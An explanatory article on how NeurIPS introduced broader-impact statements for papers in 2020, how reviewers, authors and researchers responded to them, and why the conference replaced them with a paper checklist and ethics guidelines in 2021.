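# How NeurIPS introduced broader-impact statements in 2020 and replaced them in 2021

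## The 2020 requirement: its origin, its rules and how the conference applied them

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly meeting on machine learning and computational neuroscience, and one of the largest research conferences in artificial intelligence. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, so its submission rules matter to most of the field. In February 2020 the organizers added a requirement that every paper include a broader-impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of the work and its possible positive and negative effects on society. A year later they replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

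The 2020 conference took place online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and more than 20,000 people registered, according to its general chair, Hugo Larochelle (2020). The NeurIPS fact sheet (2020) lists 9,467 submitted papers and 1,898 accepted ones, or 20 percent. Submissions had risen 38 percent since 2019, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020). To handle the volume, the organizers rejected about a tenth of the papers before full review and expected every author to be available as a reviewer, so the new statements were judged largely by people who also had to write them.

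Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato were the four program chairs, who ran the selection of papers and set its rules. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) describe the three ranks below them. A reviewer read four to six submissions. An area chair oversaw about 20, led the reviewers' discussion of each and wrote a "meta-review" explaining the decision to the authors. A senior area chair supervised around seven area chairs. Area chairs and senior area chairs made the initial decisions together, and the program chairs then finalized them with the senior area chairs. Reviewing was double blind, so reviewers and area chairs did not know who had written a paper, and the authors did not know who was reviewing it.

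### From a 2018 proposal to a conference rule

The idea behind the requirement dates from March 2018, when the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues published *It's Time to Do Something*, a proposal to change peer review across computing. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the proposal as saying that the field should expect researchers to discuss both the positive and the negative consequences of their work in the papers they submit. Hecht's group was reacting to researchers' routine emphasis on only the upsides, a point for which *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites the proposal. Peer review was an obvious way to change this habit, since almost every researcher has to go through it.

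In a 2020 guide for NeurIPS authors, Hecht wrote that "it's not your job as a reviewer to judge submissions for their impacts". Reviewers should instead judge how rigorously authors disclosed those impacts, and should be generous while standards were still forming. On this view, a paper with alarming effects passes as long as it describes them candidly rather than glossing over them. NeurIPS adopted the disclosure idea but also added an ethical test of the research itself, and most of the later confusion comes from combining the two.

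The program chairs explained the requirement in a blog post, "Getting Started with NeurIPS 2020", which Prunkl and colleagues quote. The chairs wrote that because the community's effect on society was growing, its members had to take a wider view of their technical work and consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the beneficial products of research. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) also quotes the chairs as saying that this effect was becoming "more and more pervasive". The quoted passages give a clear reason for reflection, but they don't specify what a completed statement is for or who should act on it.

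*Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the description of a workshop at the 2020 conference, mentions growing concern about harmful research and research conduct, including in work that NeurIPS itself had published. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, told VentureBeat (2020) that the rule might be a response to questionable papers from the previous year, such as one on a comment-generating algorithm that could spread misinformation on social media. At a town hall in 2019, the organizers had also raised the idea of requiring researchers to report a model's carbon footprint, but they left this out of the 2020 rules.

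Other fields already had ways to check the ethics of research, and Prunkl and colleagues compare three of them. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, consider the direct effects on those subjects before the research begins. Some computer networking conferences make their own ethical assessment of papers that involve users or user data. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, accepted a study that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge, and its program committee published the paper with a signed note at the top about the ethical controversy. Funding bodies ask about broad effects on society, but mostly about benefits. NeurIPS asked nearly everyone about broad effects, good and bad, but only after the research was done, so a statement could change how authors described a project or what they did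 next but could hardly change the project itself.

### What authors had to write

NeurIPS set the requirement in its *Call For Papers* (2020), the yearly announcement of its submission rules. Authors had to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and had to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The only reason the chairs gave in the call was "to provide a balanced perspective". They later revised the call and moved the paper deadline from May to June, but did not change this clause. Ofer (2020) copied the clause in a post on the forum LessWrong on 24 February, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, and noted that it was new that year.

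The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit on content. It went on additional pages before the references and had to be in the main file. Appendices went into a separate file that reviewers were free to ignore, so the chairs had placed the statement where reviewers would see it.

The LaTeX template, the file authors fill in to format a paper, gave more detailed guidance. Its four bullet points prompted authors to discuss who may benefit from the research, whom it may put at a disadvantage, what happens if the system fails, and whether the method exploits biases in the data. Ashurst and colleagues note that some authors followed these points closely. The template also allowed authors to "simply state this" if they believed the section did not apply to them.

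The chairs' FAQ for authors defined that opt-out more narrowly. The template left authors to judge whether a discussion applied, but the FAQ let them write that it was not applicable if the work was "very theoretical" or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen" (NeurIPS, 2020). The exemption for general work is odd because it covered some of the research that might eventually have the widest reach. A general-purpose method may have no particular application in view because it has so many possible ones, and Prunkl and colleagues single out such methods as those whose effects are hardest to foresee.

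The chairs also supplied sample sentences. For theoretical work, authors could write, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For a method or an application, the chairs offered a fill-in-the-blank template in which authors would name a potential positive impact, say that the work "may have some negative consequences because…", and warn about what a failure of the system could cause. These samples showed hurried authors what would be enough and made it easy to comply without much thought.

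For advice on how to write the section, the chairs relied almost wholly on texts by other people. The FAQ linked to the 2018 proposal, Hecht's blog post and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. It gave one example, a section of a paper by Gillick and colleagues. Ashurst and colleagues, who put the length of that example at 191 words, call the outside guides unofficial and the official guidance "very limited". They are not neutral on this point, since Carolyn Ashurst was also the lead author of the Oxford guide, but the FAQ supports their description.

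### What reviewers had to judge

Two items on the review form dealt with ethics, and NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) give both in full.

Question 11 was about the statement. Reviewers answered yes, no or only partially to whether the authors had "adequately addressed the broader impact of their work", including potential negative implications. The guidelines repeat the sentence from the call and give no further standard of adequacy, and the chairs did not attach a consequence to a "no".

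For question 12, reviewers had to say whether the research raised potential ethical concerns, for instance through methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or have "a primary purpose of harm or injury". A reviewer who answered yes had to explain briefly. The chairs told reviewers to keep the paper's overall score, on a scale from 1 to 10, independent of the answer. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper would go to ethics review by dedicated reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning.

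The examples in question 12 come word for word from the call. In its evaluation criteria, the chairs had warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Question 12 was how the chairs would learn of such submissions.

### The call against the FAQ

The chairs wrote in the call that a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds. In the FAQ, they answered no to the question of whether a submission could be rejected "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Section". An author who read both could easily think that the chairs had contradicted themselves.

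The FAQ and the call are compatible. Under the FAQ, sound and acceptable research would not be rejected because the paper's discussion of impact was thin, clumsy or even missing. The call concerns the research itself. For example, a face-recognition data set that its makers collected improperly would be a reason for rejection, however well the paper discussed it. Questions 11 and 12 are consistent with this distinction.

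The chairs never stated that distinction explicitly, so readers had to infer it. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who does not publish at NeurIPS, tried to do so in a December 2020 blog post, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*. Hullman went through the call, the FAQ, Hecht's guide and the reviewer guidelines, and compared the exercise to "doing a puzzle". Hullman arrived at roughly the reading above, but only as an assumption, and then found a flaw in it.

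A candid statement could alert a reviewer to a danger in the paper that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer could then answer yes to question 12, the ethics reviewers could take up the point, and the chairs could reject the paper. Formally, they would be rejecting it for the research, but in practice, Hullman wrote, the statement "could have effectively handed over the matches that started the fire". An author who knows of a risk that reviewers would probably miss is therefore slightly safer not mentioning it. This is the opposite of what Hecht's group wanted, and the FAQ's promise does not prevent it. Hullman did not claim to know how often authors reasoned this way.

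The FAQ referred authors to Hecht's post, which made it less clear whether reviewers should judge impacts. Hecht had told them not to, but added that this was his own proposal's view and that NeurIPS's leaders "should probably address this directly". Question 12 then asked reviewers for something close to such a judgment.

Hullman also could not tell what the chairs ultimately wanted from the statements, and found signs of two aims in the organizers' talks and texts. If the aim was reflection for its own sake, an honest statement should carry no risk for its author, but if it was to help others decide which technology to pursue, authors should expect readers to use the statements against some projects. Prunkl and colleagues, who were more sympathetic to the rule, similarly complained in February 2021 that the organizers had given little explanation of its precise purpose and that it was still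 unclear how reviewers assessed the statements.

The sources also conflict on when authors had to include the statement. In February 2020 Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that statements would appear only in camera-ready versions, the final versions of accepted papers, so as not to compromise double-blind review. In the FAQ, however, the chairs told authors to "include the section in the submission for review", and question 11 would make no sense otherwise. Littman's reason much better fits another rule that was new that year, which required authors to disclose their funding and competing interests. Those disclosures could reveal authors' identities to reviewers, and the chairs did confine them to the camera-ready version. On its page of formatting files, NeurIPS (2020) likewise restricts only funding disclosures and acknowledgements to that version.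 Littman may have confused the two rules, or the chairs may have changed their plan. The first seems more likely, because the announcement that Prunkl and colleagues quote already called for a section in authors' "submissions".

### The first ethics review

After the decisions, the program chairs published an account of the reviewing, and Hullman quotes the relevant passages. About 9 percent of submissions had no broader-impact section, or roughly 850 papers if that share applies to all 9,467. Most of the sections that were submitted ran to about 100 words. The chairs rejected no paper for omitting the section, but they announced that they would strictly require it in the camera-ready version. So in effect, the rule applied only to accepted papers and only at that final stage, which is close to what Littman had described.

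The chairs put more effort into the ethics review. They appointed an ethics advisor and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy, fairness and transparency. Thirteen papers reached this group. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted seven, whose acceptance would become final only after the area chair had checked the required changes in the camera-ready version. Some of the seven needed a thoroughly revised broader-impact section that discussed risks and ways to reduce them more clearly. Others needed changes to the work itself, such as removing problematic data sets.

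The chairs sent thirteen papers, about one submission in 730, to ethics review. These were only the papers that reviewers had both flagged and given strong technical reviews. Flagged papers with weak reviews were heading for rejection anyway and got no ethical assessment. The chairs did not report how many papers reviewers flagged in total, so the figures cannot show how common ethical concerns were or how many flags the ethics reviewers would have dismissed.

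The required revisions also bear on Hullman's worry about candor. The chairs made some authors who had said too little about risk go back and say more, but only after their papers had been flagged. An author whose paper no reviewer had flagged still faced no consequence for saying nothing about risk.

The four rejections and seven conditional acceptances account for eleven of the thirteen papers. The chairs did not say what happened to the other two. They may have accepted both without conditions after the ethics reviewers found no serious problem, or rejected them for other reasons. Prunkl and colleagues give the same figures and do not explain what happened to the two papers either.

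NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. A clause in the call allowed this from February 2020, as Ofer's copy shows, and the four rejected papers had strong technical reviews, so ethics must have decided the outcome. In a later study, Liu and colleagues wrongly write that such rejections became possible only in 2021. They may have been thinking of the FAQ's promise about the statement and stretched it to cover the whole paper. If so, the two rules were easy to confuse, since Hullman, who co-wrote the study, had quoted the four rejections in the 2020 post.

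By the chairs' account, each rejection followed an assessment involving the ethics reviewers, the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs. The chairs called the ethics review "a successful and important addition" and praised the quality of the assessments. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for the four rejections, such as breaches of professional ethics or biased data, but warned of "a fine line" between rejecting papers for such reasons and rejecting them because of their research questions. Outsiders could not tell which had happened in the four cases, because the conference had committed to publishing reviews only for accepted papers.

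## What researchers objected to, and what the 2020 statements showed

NeurIPS published the statements with the accepted papers, so outsiders could read them even though they could not see how the ethics reviewers had reached their decisions. Researchers had argued about the rule since February 2020, mostly by predicting what authors would write. Three studies soon made it possible to check some of those predictions.

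Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Both worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, and they circulated an anonymous questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Fifty people chose to answer, and 37 of them (74 percent) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether the respondents were representative of the conference's authors. Each of the 37 submitters accounts for almost three percentage points in that group's results, so the survey's figures are rough.

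Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and obtained each paper's subject area from the program chairs. With that many texts, they mostly had to rely on counts, such as the number of words and opt-outs. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) instead used a sample of 300 statements, about one in six, hand-coded for what consequences they described and how. Neither study could cover the statements in rejected papers, which made up four fifths of the submissions.

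### Leaving ethics to specialists

Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was one of the first to object. The argument began on Twitter, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Maria Skoularidou, a PhD student at Cambridge, had suggested that writing a statement might make some authors reconsider whether their work was worth submitting. Grosse asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for that reason. Grosse thought that predicting AI's effects on society is hard and takes expertise, so professional researchers and organizations should do it rather than each paper's authors. VentureBeat reported that Grosse complained the new rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and suggested asking the corporate sponsors for impact statements.

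Joseph Redmon answered Grosse's challenge with a personal example. Redmon had created YOLO, a popular system for detecting objects in images, and had quit computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" that researchers need not think about their effect on society because it is hard and other people can do it. Deborah Raji likewise told VentureBeat that leaving the matter to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Raji argued that industry turns research into products so fast that authors should consider beforehand how others will use their work.

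Redmon and Raji were talking about duty and Grosse about competence, so they could all be right. Prunkl and colleagues put the point about competence more sharply, writing that it would seem odd to make ethicists append a statement on whether their idea of fairness is feasible to compute. But they also think authors have an advantage over outside experts, because authors know a method's technical limits and can guess its applications early.

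Ashurst and colleagues found that most statements were short, with a median length of 138 words and a mean of 169, or about seven sentences. The shortest said only "Not applicable". Statements in computer vision, the field Redmon had left, averaged 166 words across 96 papers.

Most authors also seem to have kept to familiar subjects. In the sample of 300, Nanayakkara and colleagues found bias in 24 percent of statements, robustness and reliability in 21 percent and privacy in 19 percent, but labor in only 6 percent. Machine learning researchers already had technical literatures on the three most common themes. Hullman (2024) recalled in a later blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, that many of the statements were "fairly vacuous" and used words like privacy or fairness without engaging with existing research. Hullman also argued that the rule's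 premise was contradictory, because if the consequences of research are so far from obvious that they need careful thought, people who have never considered them are unlikely to describe them well. Hullman suggested having authors cite existing critical work on a technology's effects instead of relying on their own impressions.

The main exception was the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It appeared in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and won one of the conference's best paper awards. Brown and colleagues did research for this section. To assess misuse, they monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-sponsored groups. They judged that low- and mid-skill actors were no immediate threat, but that a much more reliable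 model could change this. To measure bias, they gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and found that a male word was the more likely continuation for 83 percent of 388 occupations. They also tested for bias involving race and religion, and discussed energy use.

This section supports Grosse's case as much as Redmon's. It shows that a technical paper can include a serious analysis of its consequences, but Ashurst and colleagues note that some of this paper's authors had contributed mainly that analysis. Few teams could spare people for it. Grosse was largely right about the quality of the ordinary statement. But trivialization would also mean that researchers came to take ethics less seriously, and short statements are weak evidence of that, since some of the researchers who wrote them had previously written nothing on the subject.

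### Theoretical work

Some of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents thought their research was so far from any application that a statement could only be speculation. The chairs had already partly accepted this view by allowing the opt-out.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 accepted papers that were already online as preprints. Among the "concerning trends" it listed were theory papers that implied they were exempt. One described its work as "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Another said that because its work was primarily theoretical, the impact was "difficult to ascertain", which Boyarskaya and colleagues praised as an honest admission of uncertainty. To show how people can use a general tool in ways its makers never intended, they cited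 generic sentiment classifiers, which developers built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent.

Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 opt-outs, or 10 percent of all papers. The rate was 25 percent in theory and 24 percent in optimization, compared with 2 percent in applications and 1 percent in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of the theory papers had a statement of some kind, although the FAQ had excused very theoretical work. Theory and optimization together account for only about 80 of the opt-outs. Many of the rest were presumably papers on general-purpose methods, which the FAQ also excused.

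These numbers depend on a generous definition. Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, and read only the 361 shorter ones to classify them. They found 74 of those ambiguous and counted 45 as opt-outs. The overall opt-out rate would have been 7 percent if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements and 11 percent if they had counted all of them. A bigger problem is that a theorist who wrote 80 words explaining why the work had no foreseeable effects did not count as opting out. Theory papers also had the shortest statements on average, at 117 words. Most theorists were evidently willing to write something, but the count doesn't show how many of them identified any effects.

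### The burden on authors

Some survey respondents called the requirement a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously. One described it as "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

This objection is weak as a complaint about time. The vast majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and Ashurst and colleagues report that just under half spent less than one. Almost half said it was not challenging. The statement also did not count toward the page limit. Two hours may still feel like a lot just before a deadline, and authors had no apparent reason to spend longer, since most who spent under an hour had their papers accepted.

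The rule's supporters valued the thinking it prompted more than the statements themselves. One said that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Gordon Seidoh Worley had defended the rule more modestly in a comment on Ofer's February 2020 post. Worley thought that at worst some papers would gain a section of fluff, and that over time the rule might make concern about safety and ethics more normal in the field. Another commenter predicted a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

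Prunkl and colleagues worried more about resentment than about the time the statements took. They thought researchers who found the exercise pointless might come to dislike responsible-research efforts in general. The sarcastic answers show that some researchers at least found it pointless, but the survey was taken only once, with 50 volunteers, so it cannot show whether this reaction lasted or spread. One respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration".

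### Unclear expectations

Almost 90 percent of the surveyed submitters found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, and more than 75 percent believed that reviewers did not consider the statements at all. Even so, 43 percent were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement, which would make sense if they thought almost any statement would be accepted.

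When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92 percent of respondents said examples, and guidelines came second. Fifty-six percent thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement, and some called it "too broad". Theory researchers were split about equally on the framing, so the objection did not come mainly from them. Postdocs and mid-career researchers liked it better than students and senior researchers did.

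Michael Littman, the communications chair, gave a reasonable answer when he told VentureBeat in February 2020 that norms for the statements were "not yet well established" and that he expected them to form over the next several conferences. On this view, letting researchers work out the standard themselves meant accepting some confusion in the first year.

The published statements show how confused authors were about the requirement. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors discussed only benefits, while others wrote only about effects on their own technical field. Some asked whether their paper created any new effects on society, some considered only immediate effects, for instance within six months, and some wrote about reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers can repeat a result. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that authors who listed only benefits had confused the rule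 with the "broader impacts" sections of grant applications, where funders mostly ask about benefits. The objection that the requirement was confusing has the best support of all, because both the survey and the statements back it, so it does not depend only on 50 volunteers.

Prunkl and colleagues warn that vague instructions lead to poor statements, but very prescriptive ones lead to boilerplate. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which later adopted a similar requirement, gave authors with little to say a ready-made statement that there are "many potential societal consequences", none of which needs highlighting. Hullman was amused, and remarked that this was roughly what authors would be thinking anyway.

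### Reasons to play down harm

Prunkl and colleagues expected authors to understate risks. Researchers are used to promoting their work, and those at companies have employers with products and reputations to protect. Pressure from employers could have affected more than the 6 percent of accepted papers that came entirely from industry. Ashurst and colleagues found that another 32 percent had both academic and industry affiliations, and that 13 percent of all papers had at least one author at Google.

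To test whether authors favored good news, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of four words, leaving out negated uses.

| Synonyms of | Share of statements with at least one | Average number per statement |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 90 percent | 4.6 |
| "negative" | 80 percent | 3.6 |
| "strength" | 60 percent | 1.3 |
| "limitation" | 37 percent | 0.6 |

They rightly call the counts a "crude proxy". An author who mentions a use in healthcare means it as a benefit, even without a synonym of "positive". "Positive" and "negative" are also technical terms in machine learning, as in "false positive", and both words appear in the fill-in sentences the chairs supplied. One statement in five contained no synonym of "negative", but up to half of those could be opt-outs. The table suggests that the statements emphasized benefits over harms, but it doesn't show by how much.

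Nanayakkara and colleagues give better evidence because they interpreted what authors meant. Some authors left out negative consequences, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Boyarskaya and colleagues found similar habits in their 35 preprints. One team acknowledged that its method might confuse engineers if it failed, but asserted that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Another wrote that the benefits of its research far outweighed risks "lying further downstream". A third made the outcome depend on "the motivation of the users", which left the researchers with no responsibility for it. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often each habit occurred, and some authors may have revised their statements before publication.

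Authors often played down harm, but it is harder to say why. Boyarskaya and colleagues blame what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination", meaning that people cannot picture harms they have not yet seen. But an author who hides a danger may write the same sentence as one who does not see it. Comparing industry with academia does not settle the question either. Papers from industry alone had a slightly lower opt-out rate than academic ones, 7 percent against 11, but that 7 percent is only eight papers, and authors who write a statement may still not be candid in it. OpenAI had a commercial interest in GPT-3, but its researchers deliberately wrote mostly about harms, "in order to stimulate efforts to study and mitigate them".

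### Too late to change the research

NeurIPS authors wrote about consequences after the research was done, unlike applicants to review boards and funding bodies. Prunkl and colleagues warn that putting this section at the end of a paper may teach researchers to treat ethics as an afterthought. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

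Most of the benefits that Prunkl and colleagues hoped for come after the paper, so writing the statement late does not rule them out. Authors might be the first to spot an application or a risk, which would give policymakers more time to respond. Other researchers could then work on ways to reduce the harm, and the authors might choose their next project differently. Together, the statements could also show where the field agreed about risks and which problems needed help from outside experts. The statements repeatedly raised bias, robustness and privacy, which is some evidence of such agreement. About 16 percent of the submitters in the survey, or six people, had sought outside help, so there was also a little contact with other disciplines.

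Asking earlier does not solve the problem either. Prunkl and colleagues describe Owen and Goldberg's study of a British funding call that required nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Boyarskaya and colleagues cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who described the general difficulty in the 1980s: nobody can see the need to change a technology until changing it has become expensive.

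Recent evidence from another conference suggests that ethical criticism during peer review seldom changes the research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers that reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had flagged for ethical concerns. They compared the original and later public versions of 446 papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, had altered their methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details or adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories and saw authors make concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then abandon those concessions after rejection.

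These were reviewers' flags on papers that were not accepted, so the result applies only loosely to authors' own statements. But if a reviewer's explicit objection changes the research in one case out of six, a paragraph that authors write themselves in an hour or two probably changes it less often. The 2020 ethics review did get some authors to remove problematic data sets, but acceptance of their papers depended on it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, a 2025 review, proposes that conferences collect the statement with the abstract, a week before the full paper. That might improve the writing, but a week is too short to redo a project.

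The strongest effect anyone hoped for was that some authors would decide not to submit, as Skoularidou suggested, but those papers would have left no published statements to count. The statements also could not show whether authors chose different projects afterward. Ashurst and colleagues say that one year, with little warning or guidance, was too short to judge what the requirement could achieve, and that measuring changes in attitude requires other methods, such as surveys. Because the chairs applied the rule to every paper at once, nobody could compare authors who wrote a statement with authors who did not. A reader commenting on Hullman's 2024 post suggested exempting a random half of the papers and checking a year later whether the exempted papers' effects looked any less ethical.

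## The 2021 switch to a checklist and ethics guidelines

On 26 March 2021, the new program chairs announced in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors would no longer have to write a separate broader-impact statement. Authors would instead fill in a checklist of questions on reproducibility, limitations, ethics and societal impact. The chairs also promised to publish criteria for the ethics review, which became the conference's first ethics guidelines.

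### The chairs' reasons

The chairs said they had drawn on authors' answers to a survey from the 2020 conference, talks at a workshop on broader impacts, similar efforts in other research communities, and conversations with researchers inside and outside NeurIPS. They concluded that authors wanted "more guidance" on how to do research responsibly and "more flexibility" in how they discussed it. The chairs themselves also wanted to cover aspects of responsible research beyond its effects on society, and to have authors think about it while writing the paper.

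The chairs gave no figures from the author survey and do not appear to have published its results, so outsiders can't tell how many authors asked for guidance, how many asked for flexibility, and how many wanted the requirement removed. Abuhamad and Rheault's separate survey supports the claim that authors wanted guidance, since nearly all their respondents wanted examples, but it offers much less support for the claim that they wanted flexibility.

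NeurIPS hosted the workshop "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research" online on 12 December 2020. Ashurst and colleagues organized it mainly as panel discussions because they thought social media was not always a good place to disagree productively about such a nuanced subject. The panel on ethics in peer review included Brent Hecht, who had led the 2018 proposal, and Iason Gabriel, the conference's ethics advisor. Other panels covered harms from AI research, controversial applications and norms for publishing risky work. The organizers accepted 15 papers, including Abuhamad and Rheault's survey and the study of preprints by Boyarskaya and colleagues. The workshop therefore gave the new chairs evidence that authors were confused and tended to play down harm, but the chairs did not say which arguments had persuaded them.

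The chairs called the 2020 statements and the first ethics review "a huge step forward for the community" and presented the checklist as building on them. They never said that the 2020 requirement had failed. Some of this may be courtesy, since Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, the general chair for 2021, had been one of the program chairs who introduced the statement. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that negative attitudes toward the requirement may have contributed to the change, citing a backlash on social media and the chairs' mention of author feedback. This is plausible, because authors who disliked a compulsory section would probably have asked for flexibility, but nothing the chairs wrote confirms it.

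There is better evidence that critics wanted clearer instructions. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) cites three requests for more structure and transparency: the study of 300 statements by Nanayakkara and colleagues, the article by Prunkl and colleagues, and Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The Partnership, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published its white paper on 6 May, almost six weeks after the checklist, and welcomed the checklist as a step toward more structure. The white paper could have influenced the ethics guidelines, but it came too late to influence the decision to drop the statement. However, the Partnership had co-hosted the workshop and may have argued for more structure there.

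NeurIPS could have added more structure without dropping the section. Prunkl and colleagues had recommended that organizers set expectations for the statement's length, format and scope, provide examples, and give reviewers benchmarks for judging it. They also proposed prizes for good statements and asked organizers to publish their own evaluation of the requirement. The 2021 chairs took up the request for guidance, but their announcement included neither prizes nor a detailed evaluation.

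### The checklist

NeurIPS had introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, together with a policy on submitting code and a challenge in which researchers tried to reproduce results. The 2021 chairs broadened this approach and borrowed questions, sometimes word for word, from other sources, including the ethics questions of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, and "datasheets" and "model cards", two formats for documenting data sets and models. Volunteers tried the new checklist on their own papers before the chairs released it.

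NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) contains 18 questions in five groups. The first group, for all authors, covers whether the main claims match the paper's contributions, whether the authors described limitations and discussed negative effects on society, and whether they read the ethics guidelines and made the paper conform to them. Two questions concern theoretical results, and four concern experiments, including error bars and computing power. Five concern data, code and models, and three concern crowdworkers and human subjects, including participants' estimated hourly wage. Only one of the 18 directly addresses the subject of the old statement: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?"

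Authors answered each checklist question "yes", "no" or "n/a", and could add a short justification and point to the relevant section. NeurIPS required every submission to include the completed checklist immediately after the references, and stated in its call for papers that it did not count toward the page limit. The chairs put the questions in the LaTeX template so that authors would notice them while writing.

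A "no" was acceptable because most of the questions were about disclosure. The chairs generally preferred "yes" but expected some negative answers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that these were "not a grounds for rejection". They acknowledged gray areas and told authors to use their best judgment. If every "no" had counted against a paper, authors would have had a strong reason to answer "yes" throughout, and reviewers would have learned little from the answers. The question about conforming to the ethics guidelines is different, because authors who answered "no" there would be admitting a possible problem with the research itself. The chairs said that "no" was fine for "some questions" but did not list them.

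The chairs also promised to tell reviewers that authors "should be rewarded, rather than punished" for openness about limitations and possible harm. This addressed part of Hullman's objection that the 2020 rules made it slightly safer to say nothing than to be candid, but reviewers could still flag a candid paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers could only comment, but the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The chairs did not explain how reviewers should reward candor in their scores.

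### The case for and against each change

The table compares the rules for discussing effects on society.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative |
| Place | A separate section before the references | Anywhere, including the supplement |
| Space | No limit, on top of eight content pages | Within nine content pages |
| Final version | Section compulsory | No compulsory section; checklist optional |

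The chairs did not explain why they stopped asking for positive effects, but the 2020 statements suggest a good reason, since many dwelt on benefits and passed quickly over harms. Researchers also tend to describe the benefits of their work when they explain why it matters, so asking for them again mostly invites repetition. However, readers can hardly weigh a risk without knowing what the research is good for, which is why Partnership on AI recommends that researchers name the legitimate uses of clearly risky work. The *Responsible NLP Research checklist* from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system in computational linguistics, is largely based on the NeurIPS one but calls for a discussion of "positive or negative" effects. NeurIPS authors could still mention benefits in 2021, although the checklist no longer prompted them to, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was important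 to do so.

Researchers could put the discussion anywhere, which suited the chairs' aim of making it part of the paper. NeurIPS (2021) suggested in its FAQ the introduction, the conclusion, a separate section or, where appropriate, the supplement. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that a separate section could make ethics look like an afterthought, and a researcher who discusses misuse next to the method may describe it more precisely. But readers no longer had a fixed place to look, and Ashurst and colleagues expected that it would be harder to follow how researchers discussed societal impact. Liu and colleagues had to write a program to search the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact". Reviewers could also easily miss a discussion in the supplement, because they did not have to read supplements.

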